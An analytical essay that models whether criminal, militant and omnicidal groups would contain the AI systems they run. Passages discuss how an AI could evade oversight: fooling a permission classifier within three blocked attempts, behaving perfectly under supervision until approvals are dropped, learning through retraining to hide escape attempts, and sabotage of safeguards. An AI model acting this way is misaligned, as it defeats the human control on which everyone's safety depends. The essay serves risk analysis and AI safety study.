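Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s · e to the team, so the cut gains it d · s · e/µ. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs it d/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

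s = µ / (e · n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
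| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Knowledge of skill also affects safety, in less obvious ways. A team that knows it is unskilled cuts its safety to compensate. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and it chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. A leader who is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, while one with a large lead can choose complete safety because the runner-up has no reason to chase it.

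Adding teams occasionally lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled. A higher µ always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

### How well the model fits gangs

The assumption of a single winner fits gangs worst. A ransomware gang with the second-best AI can still find victims, and a gang that downloads its models isn't trying to build the first powerful AI. Gangs do compete in smaller races, for example to recruit the same partners or to exploit a new software flaw before victims fix it. Losing one of these costs a gang some income, which is a much weaker reason to give up safety than the prospect of losing a race with only one winner.

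In another respect, the model overestimates how careful gangs would be. In the model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, so teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution. A gang that bears only a small part of the damage would skimp on precautions even if it had no rivals.

Enmity (e) probably varies a lot between groups. Criminal gangs mostly want each other's customers and partners, but militant groups that regard each other as traitors could have an e of 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

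AI may also be reducing µ. If all gangs can download the same models, skill separates them less, and a gang has to take risks to get ahead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed hackers had over individuals. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored how worrying each user's work with AI was and found that the user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. They expect attackers to differ mainly in how well they can build systems that let an AI carry out many steps by itself. Building these systems also takes skill, but gangs would be competing to give their AI the most autonomy, which is what containment limits.

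Gangs also hide from each other, which is safer in the model. However, ransomware gangs advertise their victims to frighten future ones, and a gang that believes its rivals' boasts may overestimate how far behind it is.

The spending model can account for rivals in the same way it accounts for the police. Suppose the gang with $20 million at stake loses 50 cents of business to faster gangs for every dollar it spends on containment. It then spends $1.9 million instead of $2.3 million, and the risk of escape rises from 5% to 7.5%. This effect is much smaller than in the race between developers, but it would grow if customers or partners moved quickly to whichever gang had the fastest AI.

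### Theft by rivals

A gang with a better AI than its rivals has to worry that one of them will steal it, which can justify precautions that the risk of escape alone would not. Suppose the gang could spend another $1 million on a disconnected machine that cut the risk of escape from 5% to 1.8%. That would reduce its expected losses by only about $630,000. But if the machine also cut the risk of theft from 20% to 10%, and a theft would cost the gang $5 million, expected losses would fall by another $500,000. The total reduction of about $1.13 million would be more than the machine costs.

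Criminals already steal access to AI. Anthropic reported that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took AI access keys from a victim's systems and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's misuse report also names Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Neither case involves one gang robbing another, and a gang's AI may hardly be worth stealing if it is a downloaded model with only light retraining. A thief would probably be more interested in the money and victims' records that the AI can reach.

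Only some measures against theft also contain the AI. Disconnecting the machine from the network does both, but a better password on the gang's server does nothing to contain an AI already running there. Fear of theft could even make a gang less careful, if it hid spare copies in several places or rushed to use its AI before a rival got hold of it.

People who end up with a stolen AI may not know which of its restrictions mattered. Someone using a stolen access key has especially little at stake, since another organisation pays the bill and investigators will probably look at that organisation first.

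### Do competing militants escalate?

According to the political science theory of outbidding, militant groups competing for the same supporters use more violence to prove that they are the most committed or capable. If that is right, such groups might also loosen the restrictions on their AI to get more spectacular results from it.

The evidence for outbidding is mixed. Findley and Young (2012), in *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?*, tested the theory and found little support for it. Conrad and Greene think such studies were wrong to count attacks, because competition should have more effect on the kind of violence groups use. Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, examined terrorism in every country between 1970 and 2015 and found more violence where more groups were active. Describing a related study, they add that additional groups should increase violence less where the government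 polices recruitment well, because there are fewer recruits to compete for.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They modelled the rivalry between the Palestinian groups Hamas and Fatah as a game in which each group decides every month whether to attack, and attacks can shift public support. They fitted the model to opinion surveys from 1994 to 2018 and estimated how violent each group would have been if it had expected no violence from the other. Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34% more violent. But between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was much more popular, competition from Fatah made Hamas 4% less violent.

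Fatah gained more support from each attack than Hamas did, so Hamas had less reason to compete when it was far behind. In the racing model, a runner-up also gives up if the leader is far enough ahead. Because rivalry can increase or reduce violence, counting groups and attacks across many countries may show no effect even when rivalry matters a great deal.

Some groups have competed by being less violent than their rivals. *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) gives the example of Peru's Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, which chose less violent but highly symbolic attacks to set itself apart from the Shining Path. In Syria, Jabhat al-Nusra gave up indiscriminate attacks in cities to avoid losing local support, and this change also distinguished it from the Islamic State.

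A group could hardly win supporters this way by containing its AI, because supporters can't see the restrictions. They would see what the AI achieved and whether it harmed them. A militant group would get no credit for preventing an escape, so rivalry would encourage it to loosen its AI's restrictions if that produced visible successes. Findley and Young's result is a reason to doubt that this pressure is strong everywhere, but it offers little reassurance about close rivals, especially if they think an AI could win them support without killing the people they depend on.

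### The cost of asking permission

Even a group with no rivals has a reason to give its AI more autonomy. Suppose an agent can finish a job with an hour of work, but stops 12 times for approval and waits five minutes each time. Each job then takes two hours, so even if somebody is always awake to answer, the agent can finish only 12 jobs a day instead of the 24 it could finish without approvals.

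The temptation to drop an approval also grows as fewer remain. Dropping the first of the 12 lets the agent do about half a job more each day, while dropping the last adds nearly two jobs, because the same five minutes is a larger share of a shorter job. With no approvals left, nobody has to stay up at night to give them.

Other forms of containment also take ongoing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes keeping an agent in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure the environment for each new thing the agent needs to do. A gang that keeps finding new uses for its AI would have to keep reconfiguring the environment or start making exceptions to the isolation.

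### What ordinary users do

Law-abiding people give AI agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who have had 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it.

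The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. The top 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

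People also supervise difficult work less closely. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so checking every step takes longer. A gang's AI may well have the most opportunity to do something unexpected on these complex tasks.

Requiring human approval may do little to contain an AI, even in groups that keep the requirement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.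 The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they knew someone was evaluating them.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was explaining why it had made the check the default, but the difference is very large. A gang could therefore speed up its AI and improve its containment by replacing its human approver with a good automatic check. But many users don't replace the approver with anything, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

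The automatic check also misses some deliberate attempts to get past it. In tests with artificial attacks, it missed 7% even after Anthropic had improved it. Claude Code hands decisions back to a person after three blocked actions in a row. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an AI would have about a one in five chance of getting something through within three attempts. Otherwise, the decision would pass to a person who had probably stopped reading the requests. A gang's own version would probably be worse, particularly if the gang used a copy of the same untrusted AI as the checker.

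### How much attackers leave to AI

Attackers have also been giving AI more autonomy. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using AI to carry out attacks as well as to get advice on them. That November, the company disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. AI CERTs reports that AI performed up to 90% of the tactical steps in that campaign, but notes that outsiders had little means of checking the figure.

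Most attackers were still far from that level. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 used AI to move around inside a victim's network. Most used it mainly to prepare, for example by writing malware. The share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year ending in March 2026 to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

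The September 2026 report on misuse describes AI acting with more autonomy. In most of the hacking operations it covers, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. AI agents did nearly everything in one theft of login data from more than 40 organisations, which took about 34 hours. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so the average criminal gives AI less autonomy than they suggest. Anthropic also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

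In the 3AM ransomware attack on British schools, a person seems to have chosen the steps while a model retried failed commands. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from September 10 to 19, 2026, and encrypted 37 machines. The steps that Baciu attributes to a person came two to sixteen minutes apart, much more slowly than the retries. The person was the slowest part of the operation, so the obvious way to speed up such an attack would be to let the model choose more of the steps.

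Bitdefender thinks this arrangement makes economic sense for attackers and expects it to become more common in 2027. The attackers needed no extra skill or money. But investigators could not tell which model they used, or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. If so, that person had a chance to read every command before it ran. That would be fairly strict supervision, although the attackers may have worked that way only because they had no software to do the copying.

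Anthropic's September report notes that anyone can download ready-made programs that let an AI run each stage of an attack. A gang that uses one may never go through a cautious period, because its AI starts with whatever autonomy the program's developers chose.

### Learning from tasks without incident

A group that does start out cautious can reason its way towards giving its AI more autonomy. Suppose it has $20 million at stake and thinks there is a 5% chance per task that its AI would escape if nobody approved its actions. It isn't very sure of this number. Its belief resembles that of someone who has watched 20 tasks and seen one escape, which statisticians call a Beta(1,19) distribution. The average of this distribution is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Every task without an incident adds one to the 19, so after m such tasks the group's estimate is

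1 / (20 + m)

Letting the AI work without approval would earn the group an extra $500,000 per task. At first, the group estimates a 5% chance per task of an escape that would lose it $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so it keeps a person in charge. After 50 uneventful tasks, the group lowers its estimate to about 1.4%. The expected loss is now about $286,000 per task, which is less than the extra earnings, so the group lets the AI work without approval.

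The group would have changed its mind after 21 tasks, when the estimate first drops below 2.5%. Rivals could make it change its mind sooner. If it would also lose $300,000 of business per task by staying slower than a competitor, autonomy would be worth $800,000 per task, and the group would accept autonomy after six uneventful tasks.

The group in this example started with a reasonable estimate, collected evidence and followed it. But it collected all the evidence while a person was approving the AI's actions, and it is using that evidence to predict what the AI will do when nobody is. The AI may act differently without that check, just as a cashier who is honest while the owner counts the till every night may not be honest after the counting stops.

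### An AI that waits for a better chance

Suppose the group thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is waiting, meaning that it will behave perfectly under supervision and escape as soon as it can work without approval. Otherwise, the AI is the ordinary kind in the example above, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

A waiting AI is certain to get through 50 supervised tasks without an incident. An ordinary one would do so only 19/69, or about 28%, of the time, given the group's beliefs about it. So the uneventful record is evidence that the AI is waiting, and by Bayes' rule the group should raise its estimate of that from 10% to

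0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.28) = 29%

The 50 tasks that persuaded the group to trust its AI should instead have raised the group's estimate of the risk on the first task without approval from 14.5% to about 30%, and the expected loss from $2.9 million to about $6 million.

Even a slight suspicion that the AI is waiting can justify refusing it autonomy. If the group initially puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss after 50 tasks is still $980,000, nearly twice what autonomy would earn on that task. The group would accept only if its initial estimate were below about 0.3%. After 500 uneventful tasks, a group that started at 1% should think it 22% likely that the AI is waiting, because an ordinary AI would rarely complete that many without incident.

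These figures compare the risk and reward of a single task. A group that planned to run hundreds of tasks without approval might still knowingly take the risk, since its total earnings could be much more than $20 million. Trying a few tasks without approval wouldn't show whether the AI could be trusted, because it might behave well if it suspected a trap or was waiting for access to more money or machines.

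Waiting would also help the AI if a person was approving its actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were about a third as likely to stop a dangerous command after 50 requests as they were early in a session. A group might remain suspicious of its AI while the member who answers the requests approves them by habit.

Today's agents mostly fail because they misunderstand something or pursue a task too eagerly. Such failures turn up sooner or later whether or not anyone is watching, so the simple estimate of 1/(20 + m) may be roughly right for these agents. But a gang that has profited for years from giving its agents more autonomy after each good run would have no obvious moment to stop, even though the method stops working once an AI can tell when it is safer to wait before misbehaving.

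### Do small failures teach caution?

One reason for hope is that AI agents often make small mistakes before large ones, and people learn from them. In the example, if the group treated a minor but alarming failure on the 51st task as seriously as an escape, its estimate of the risk per task would rise from 1.4% to 2/71, or 2.8%. The expected loss would then be about $563,000 per task, so the group would bring back approvals.

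They wouldn't last long, because after ten more tasks without an incident the estimate would be below 2.5% again and the group would remove them. One failure would have a lasting effect only if the group saw it as evidence of a different kind of danger, rather than as one bad result among many good ones.

Anthropic's study of autonomy offers some support for the hopeful view. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which can be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They were mostly learning how to get better work out of the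 agent, which doesn't necessarily make them better at noticing one that is trying to deceive them.

Criminals may also learn only to prevent the specific mistake that cost them money. After the first JADEPUFFER attack lost its encryption key, the operator fixed that problem, but there is no sign that the operator gave the agent less freedom. The cheapest fix is often a better instruction or new software.

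Gangs can't learn much from each other's failures. A company like Anthropic publishes reports on its incidents, but a gang that lost control of an AI would have good reason to keep quiet, since admitting it would scare off partners and attract the police. Suppose 20 gangs let their AIs act without approval, and one is ruined when its AI escapes. Others in the business would see 19 gangs making more money than before and one that had stopped answering messages. Criminal gangs often go silent, so the others might not suspect an escape.

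A group might also respond to a small failure by retraining its AI until the failure stopped. This could help if the AI had made a mistake. If the AI had been testing its restrictions, retraining might remove its wish to escape, or might only teach it to avoid attempts that the group could detect. The group would see a clean record either way, and would probably start removing approvals again.

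## Would groups that seek mass death contain their AI?

A group that wants to kill a very large number of people still has a reason to contain its AI if its members expect to survive the killing, because an escaped AI might kill them too. Only a group that wants everyone dead, including its own members, could welcome every death an escaped AI might cause, and even that group might want to control its AI for a while.

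### Who would want everyone dead?

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a world in which every citizen can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. Someone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Few violent people meet both conditions. Political groups need survivors to govern or win over, and most suicide bombers die for a community they expect to outlive them.

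In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone, but thought that one could well emerge. Some religious groups have had one of these wishes. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected an alien spacecraft to collect them, killed themselves and nobody else. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring on a world war, but taught that its own followers would survive.

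In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres sorts dangerous people by their aims. Some want to kill a large part of humanity, some to destroy civilisation, some to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and some to cause human extinction. These aims can overlap, although many such people treat only one as their ultimate goal.

An escaped AI could easily go too far for the first three. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. RISE needed a planet that could still support life and a way to spare its own members, and an AI outside its control might have left it with neither.

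People who want to destroy civilisation may not want to kill everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial society to collapse but did not want humans to die out. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, expects people like him to avoid weapons that might kill everyone. An escaped AI would also suit them badly because it would need electricity, computer chips and factories, so it might well expand the industrial system they hate.

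### Believing that an escape would spare you

How much a group that seeks mass death spends on containment depends on whether its members think an escape would kill them. In the spending model, a gang of twenty people who each valued staying alive at $10 million had $220 million at stake if any escape would kill them all. It spent $4.7 million on containment and accepted a 0.45% risk of escape.

Now suppose the twenty members belong to a sect whose leader has told them their faith will protect them. They think an escape would kill everyone else, but put their own chance of dying at only 5%. Their stake falls to $30 million, so they spend $2.7 million and run a 3.3% risk. If the leader is wrong, they are running seven times the risk they would accept if they knew the truth.

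The sect may also think an escape would help to start the war it has been waiting for. If it values that at $28 million, its stake falls to $2 million. This is the model's cut-off, so the sect buys no containment and runs the full 50% risk.

Not every prophecy has this effect. If a prophecy names a particular enemy or date, the group needs a weapon it can aim and time, but an escaped AI would choose its own targets and timing. A sect that expected to rule the survivors would also have to consider whether the AI would let it do so.

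### Aum Shinrikyo's changing doctrine

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group that sought mass death and expected to survive it. It released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect for their 2011 report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, which is the source of much of what outsiders know about the group's weapons programmes. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that report and is by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early part of the report's research.

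Aum grew out of a yoga studio. By 1985 its founder, Shoko Asahara, was predicting an apocalypse and teaching that he and his followers were the key to preventing it. He later decided that nobody could prevent it but that members of the sect would survive. In the end, he taught that they should hasten it by launching attacks.

Aum would have viewed an AI escape differently at each stage. A sect trying to prevent the apocalypse should fear an escape, and one that expects to survive it might worry mostly about its own safety. Once the sect wants to hasten the apocalypse, it might see an escape as progress. A group could therefore set up good containment and then lose interest in it, even if neither the AI nor the group's knowledge of it has changed.

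Bleek thinks the last change came after the parliamentary election of 1990, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that members attempted a biological attack in Tokyo that March or April to punish the voters. It dates Asahara's talk of an inevitable Armageddon that would purify the world to 1991. If that order is right, the full doctrine followed the humiliation. It would then be risky to judge how a sect will treat its AI from its published beliefs, because its leader might rewrite them after a setback.

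Aum had also made it hard for anyone inside to object. When a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body burned to hide the death from the authorities. The dead man's best friend lost faith in the sect and tried to leave, and members killed him. About a dozen people in the inner circle later carried out the murders and attacks themselves, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. A member of such a group who thought its AI was getting out of control would have good reason to keep quiet.

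### How careful was Aum?

Aum could have afforded to be careful. One of its leaders put its net worth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion. Neither Bleek nor the National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) gives a figure for Aum's spending on worker protection, so its actions are the only evidence of how careful it was.

Aum took some precautions. According to the National Academies, its purpose-built chemical laboratory had a modest level of computer control and air handling. Workers had masks, and when one senior member collapsed after exposure to sarin, an injection of an antidote they had on hand saved his life. An accident later shut down the main plant, which was still idle at the time of the subway attack.

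These precautions often failed. At least once, workers ran out of the building to escape the fumes. In 1994 a leak contaminated the soil outside, and plants around the commune died. In the biological programme, one member fell into a tank and nearly drowned, and others accidentally exposed themselves to what they were spraying. Bleek reports that none of them became ill, most likely because the sect never managed to obtain a dangerous organism. He thinks that if the sect had obtained one, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it.

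The harmless accidents gave Aum no reason to become more careful. Its biological workers were extremely careless, but they did no harm because the organism they handled wasn't lethal. A group could pick up the same habits by running weak AI models with almost no restrictions. Little would go wrong, and the group might then treat a far more capable model the same way.

Bleek thinks that ordinary members probably staffed the weapons plants without being told what the plants were for, so many of the people at risk may not have known it. These members had the most reason to want protection but no say in how much to buy. The inner circle also exposed itself by carrying out attacks in person, so the leaders were not simply sacrificing their followers.

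Aum reacted more strongly to the police than to its own accidents. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The officers didn't know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities to avoid discovery. This was the safest step it took in five years, but it had resumed its weapons work by 1992.

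Aum's carelessness should also have exposed it. Investigators found traces of sarin's breakdown products in the contaminated soil, which strongly implicated the sect in an attack that had killed several people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. But Japanese law protected registered religious groups from investigation, and the police chose not to confront Aum. If the police had acted, later groups would have had a famous example of a leak that destroyed the group responsible.

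Aum seems to have guarded against immediate dangers to its members, and more strongly against being caught, but otherwise accepted a great deal of risk. It might have been less careful with an AI, since an AI waiting to escape gives less warning than poisonous fumes.

### When a group would gain from an escape

Unlike Aum, a group that wants everyone dead can have a negative stake. Suppose such a group thinks its AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it stays under control and a 30% chance if it escapes. Suppose also that the group would pay $1 million for each percentage point added to its chance of success. An escape is then worth $20 million to the group, so its stake is minus $20 million.

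In the spending model, containment now costs the group money and also reduces its expected gain from an escape. Without precautions, the AI has a 50% chance of escaping, which is worth an average of $10 million to the group. Spending $1 million on containment would cut that chance to 18% and the expected gain to $3.7 million. The group would therefore refuse containment even if somebody else paid for it. If it had to choose between controlling the AI permanently and releasing it, it would release it.

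Now suppose the group thinks an escaped AI has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, perhaps because most escaped AIs would not try to. An early escape would lower the group's chance of success by nine percentage points, so it has $9 million at stake. It spends $1.5 million on containment and accepts an 11% risk of escape, twice the risk that the profit-seeking gang accepts. It still contains its AI better than a small ransomware gang with less than $2 million to lose, which spends nothing on containment.

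The group would want containment only until it had used the AI. If its attempt failed, it would have no further reason to keep the AI locked up, and a 1% chance would be better than none. The table shows the chance of killing everyone under each plan, assuming that a failed attempt doesn't affect what an escaped AI could do later.

| Plan | If an escaped AI has a 30% chance | If an escaped AI has a 1% chance |
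|---|---|---|
| Release the AI at once | 30% | 1% |
| Use it under control and never release it | 10% | 10% |
| Use it under control, then release it | 37% | 10.9% |

Even the group that expects more from an escape would therefore do best to control its AI at first, as long as it could still release the AI after a failed attempt. But a failed attempt might bring the police. If the group thinks it has more than about a 26% chance of losing the AI before it can release it, it would do better to release the AI at once. Fear of a raid could therefore lead a group that had planned to contain its AI for months to release it immediately.

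A group that wants its own AI to escape containment may want other people's AI to escape too. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe terrorists who, instead of causing a disaster directly, might sabotage the measures that protect humanity from one, such as the safeguards around a superhuman AI. They think such sabotage would take more technical understanding than an ordinary attack. Even a company that contains its AI well has to consider outsiders who want the containment to fail.

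### An escaped AI would have its own aims

The group's 30% estimate is probably a guess. Torres treats a superintelligent AI as an agent that makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. It might kill everyone without wanting to, because people were in its way or because it had another use for the materials in their bodies. It might also do something else entirely.

A group that wants everyone dead would still need to contain its AI, even after telling it to kill everyone, because the group can't reliably make an AI share any of its aims, including extinction. The AI could turn out not to care about killing people, through the same technical failure that would leave a company with an AI that doesn't care about people.

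An escaped AI might protect people for a time, because it would need power stations, chip factories and the workers who run them until it could replace them all. A group trying to kill those workers would be one of the more obvious threats to the AI, and the AI would have a lot of information about the group.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible extinctions by who intends the killing and includes a fictional scenario for each type. In the scenario about small groups, the plotters train themselves and their AI systems in simulated worlds until the plan works, then carry it out in the real world. In the scenario about AI systems with their own intentions, the systems win a world war, give the surviving humans pleasant, entertaining lives, and exterminate them only after building an economy that runs without people.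 A group that released an untrustworthy AI in the hope of the first scenario might get the second, or an AI that never exterminated the survivors.

Whether such a group would contain its AI depends partly on why it wants extinction. According to Torres, people who want to end all suffering would prefer a weapon that is very likely to kill everyone over one that might leave many people alive and worse off. An escaped AI fits that preference poorly. Suppose the group thinks a controlled AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and an escaped AI has a 30% chance. Suppose it also thinks an escaped AI might keep humans alive in misery, which it considers as bad as extinction is good. If it puts the chance of that misery above 20%, releasing the AI is worse for its goals than keeping control of it.

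Someone who wants destruction for its own sake would care much less about the difference. So would someone acting out of rage, who might not make any estimate at all.

### ChaosGPT

In 2023 somebody built ChaosGPT, an AI agent with the explicit goal of destroying the world. It was one of the first looped agents, according to the essay *The desire to end the world*. A looped agent is a program that keeps feeding a language model's output back into it, so that it keeps working towards a goal without new instructions. The language models of the time were far too weak to destroy the world.

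ChaosGPT is weak evidence of what a serious omnicidal group would do, because its maker may have meant it as a joke or a provocation. Still, someone was willing to give an AI the goal of destroying humanity and let it run almost as soon as the software existed. A person who does this for fun wants only entertainment. They would probably not do it if they believed the AI could succeed, but they may not realize that it could until it is too late.

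The essay is concerned less with sects than with people who are half aware of a wish to end the world and express it by running dangerous experiments or building self-improving AI. This idea is speculative and hard to test, but if it is right, some operators who say they want to control their AI may be less careful than they believe.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, exploded a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Investigators called the bombing terrorism, and PBS's *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025) reported that his writings seemed to express antinatalism, the view that people should not have children.

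According to *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025), Bartkus called himself a promortalist in the manifesto attributed to him. Antinatalists object to creating new human lives, and "efilists" extend the objection to every being that can suffer. Promortalists go further and think it better for such beings to die sooner rather than later, whether or not they consent. The manifesto includes the phrase "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life".

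The FBI's statement that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations" may be misleading. Baumgartner cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who points out that efilists believe they have a moral duty to end suffering, whereas nihilists deny that such duties exist. Bartkus also wrote that death should preferably be peaceful. Someone who took that seriously would have a reason not to release an AI that might kill people slowly or not kill them at all, but Bartkus's choice of a car bomb suggests that he may not have.

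Bartkus used an AI chat application to look up information about explosives, according to records cited in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Nothing in the department's account suggests that he ran his own AI agent or tried to free one, so the case offers no direct evidence about containment.

The case is better evidence about motives. If the manifesto is his, Bartkus seems to have met both of Torres's conditions, since he accepted his own death and wanted life on Earth to end. He may not have been entirely alone, since prosecutors alleged that a man who shared his views had sent him materials and stayed at his home for two weeks. That man died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so no court tested the charge.

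### Why threats of punishment fail

The threat of prison gives a profit-seeking gang some reason to keep its AI from escaping, but it gives an omnicidal group almost none, because the members expect to be dead. Even a death sentence would only threaten them with a death they have already accepted. Offering lighter sentences for good containment or for reporting an escape doesn't help either, since the members don't plan to serve any sentence.

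Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that even if researchers work out how to build a superhuman AI that is safe for humanity, a terrorist could ignore their advice and build one without any safeguards.

The police can still stop such a group by arresting its members before they act. They may also be able to deter the people around it. Prosecutors say that Bartkus's alleged supplier flew to Europe four days after the bombing, which suggests that he wanted to avoid prison, regardless of his views on human extinction. An omnicidal group that has to rent computers or hire a programmer would depend on people who have ordinary fears, such as going to prison.

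Hunting for these groups could also lead to an AI's escape, even if the groups have no AI of their own. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a government that hastily removes the restrictions on a superhuman AI so that it can use the AI to track down terrorists.

### People who would welcome replacement

Some people would accept the end of humanity without hating people. One motive for murder that Critch and Tsimerman list is a wish for a "fresh start", in which AI replaces humans and is free of their flaws. People can also hold a gentler version of this view. Someone might think of advanced AI as humanity's child, expect it to take over eventually, and hope that the last humans live long and comfortable lives.

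Environmentalists are similarly split. Torres points out that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. They want humans to stop having children. Nobody should treat them as potential murderers just because some potential murderers share their view.

Such a person would be more dangerous in charge of an AI's restrictions than a member of the extinction movement is at home. They might see containment as imprisonment and want to free the AI. Suppose one of the twenty members of the profit-seeking gang is a programmer who thinks this way and wishes nobody any harm. The gang has $20 million at stake, so each member stands to lose about $1 million. If the programmer would give up more than that to see the AI free, then the programmer's own stake is negative, even though the gang's isn't, and the gang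 could lose control of its AI because of that one member.

A thoughtful person with these views should still hesitate, because anyone who wants a worthy successor should care what it is like. An AI that a gang has hurriedly retrained for fraud is a poor candidate, since its goals might not include art, knowledge, happiness or anything else that made replacement seem attractive. Anyone who cared about those things would want the AI contained at least until they knew its goals, which nobody can yet determine reliably.

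### How rare are omnicidal groups?

Kallenborn and Ackerman mostly accept the usual objection that people who seek mass death are too few and too weak to worry about. They think that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity, but that groups with this aim are much rarer. One person might conceivably manage it, but at present it would be much easier for several people working together, and in most cases all of them would have to want it. People join violent groups out of family loyalty, romance or a taste for excitement, but few would agree to kill everyone for those reasons. That leaves groups with a shared ideology, and only a few ideologies lead people to want human extinction.

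The two researchers discuss three ideologies. The first holds that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, and the second that humanity must disappear so that nature can recover. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that the main aim should be to reduce suffering. The researchers know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it. They find that the ambitions of would-be world destroyers have far exceeded their abilities, and conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

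Figures on terrorism support the claim that intent is rare. The forum post *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) reports about 10,600 terrorist attacks a year worldwide between 2010 and 2019, or roughly one for every 700,000 people. In Western countries, the rate was one for every three million. Most attacks killed nobody. Even among people who told pollsters that political or religious violence was sometimes justified, very few carried any out.

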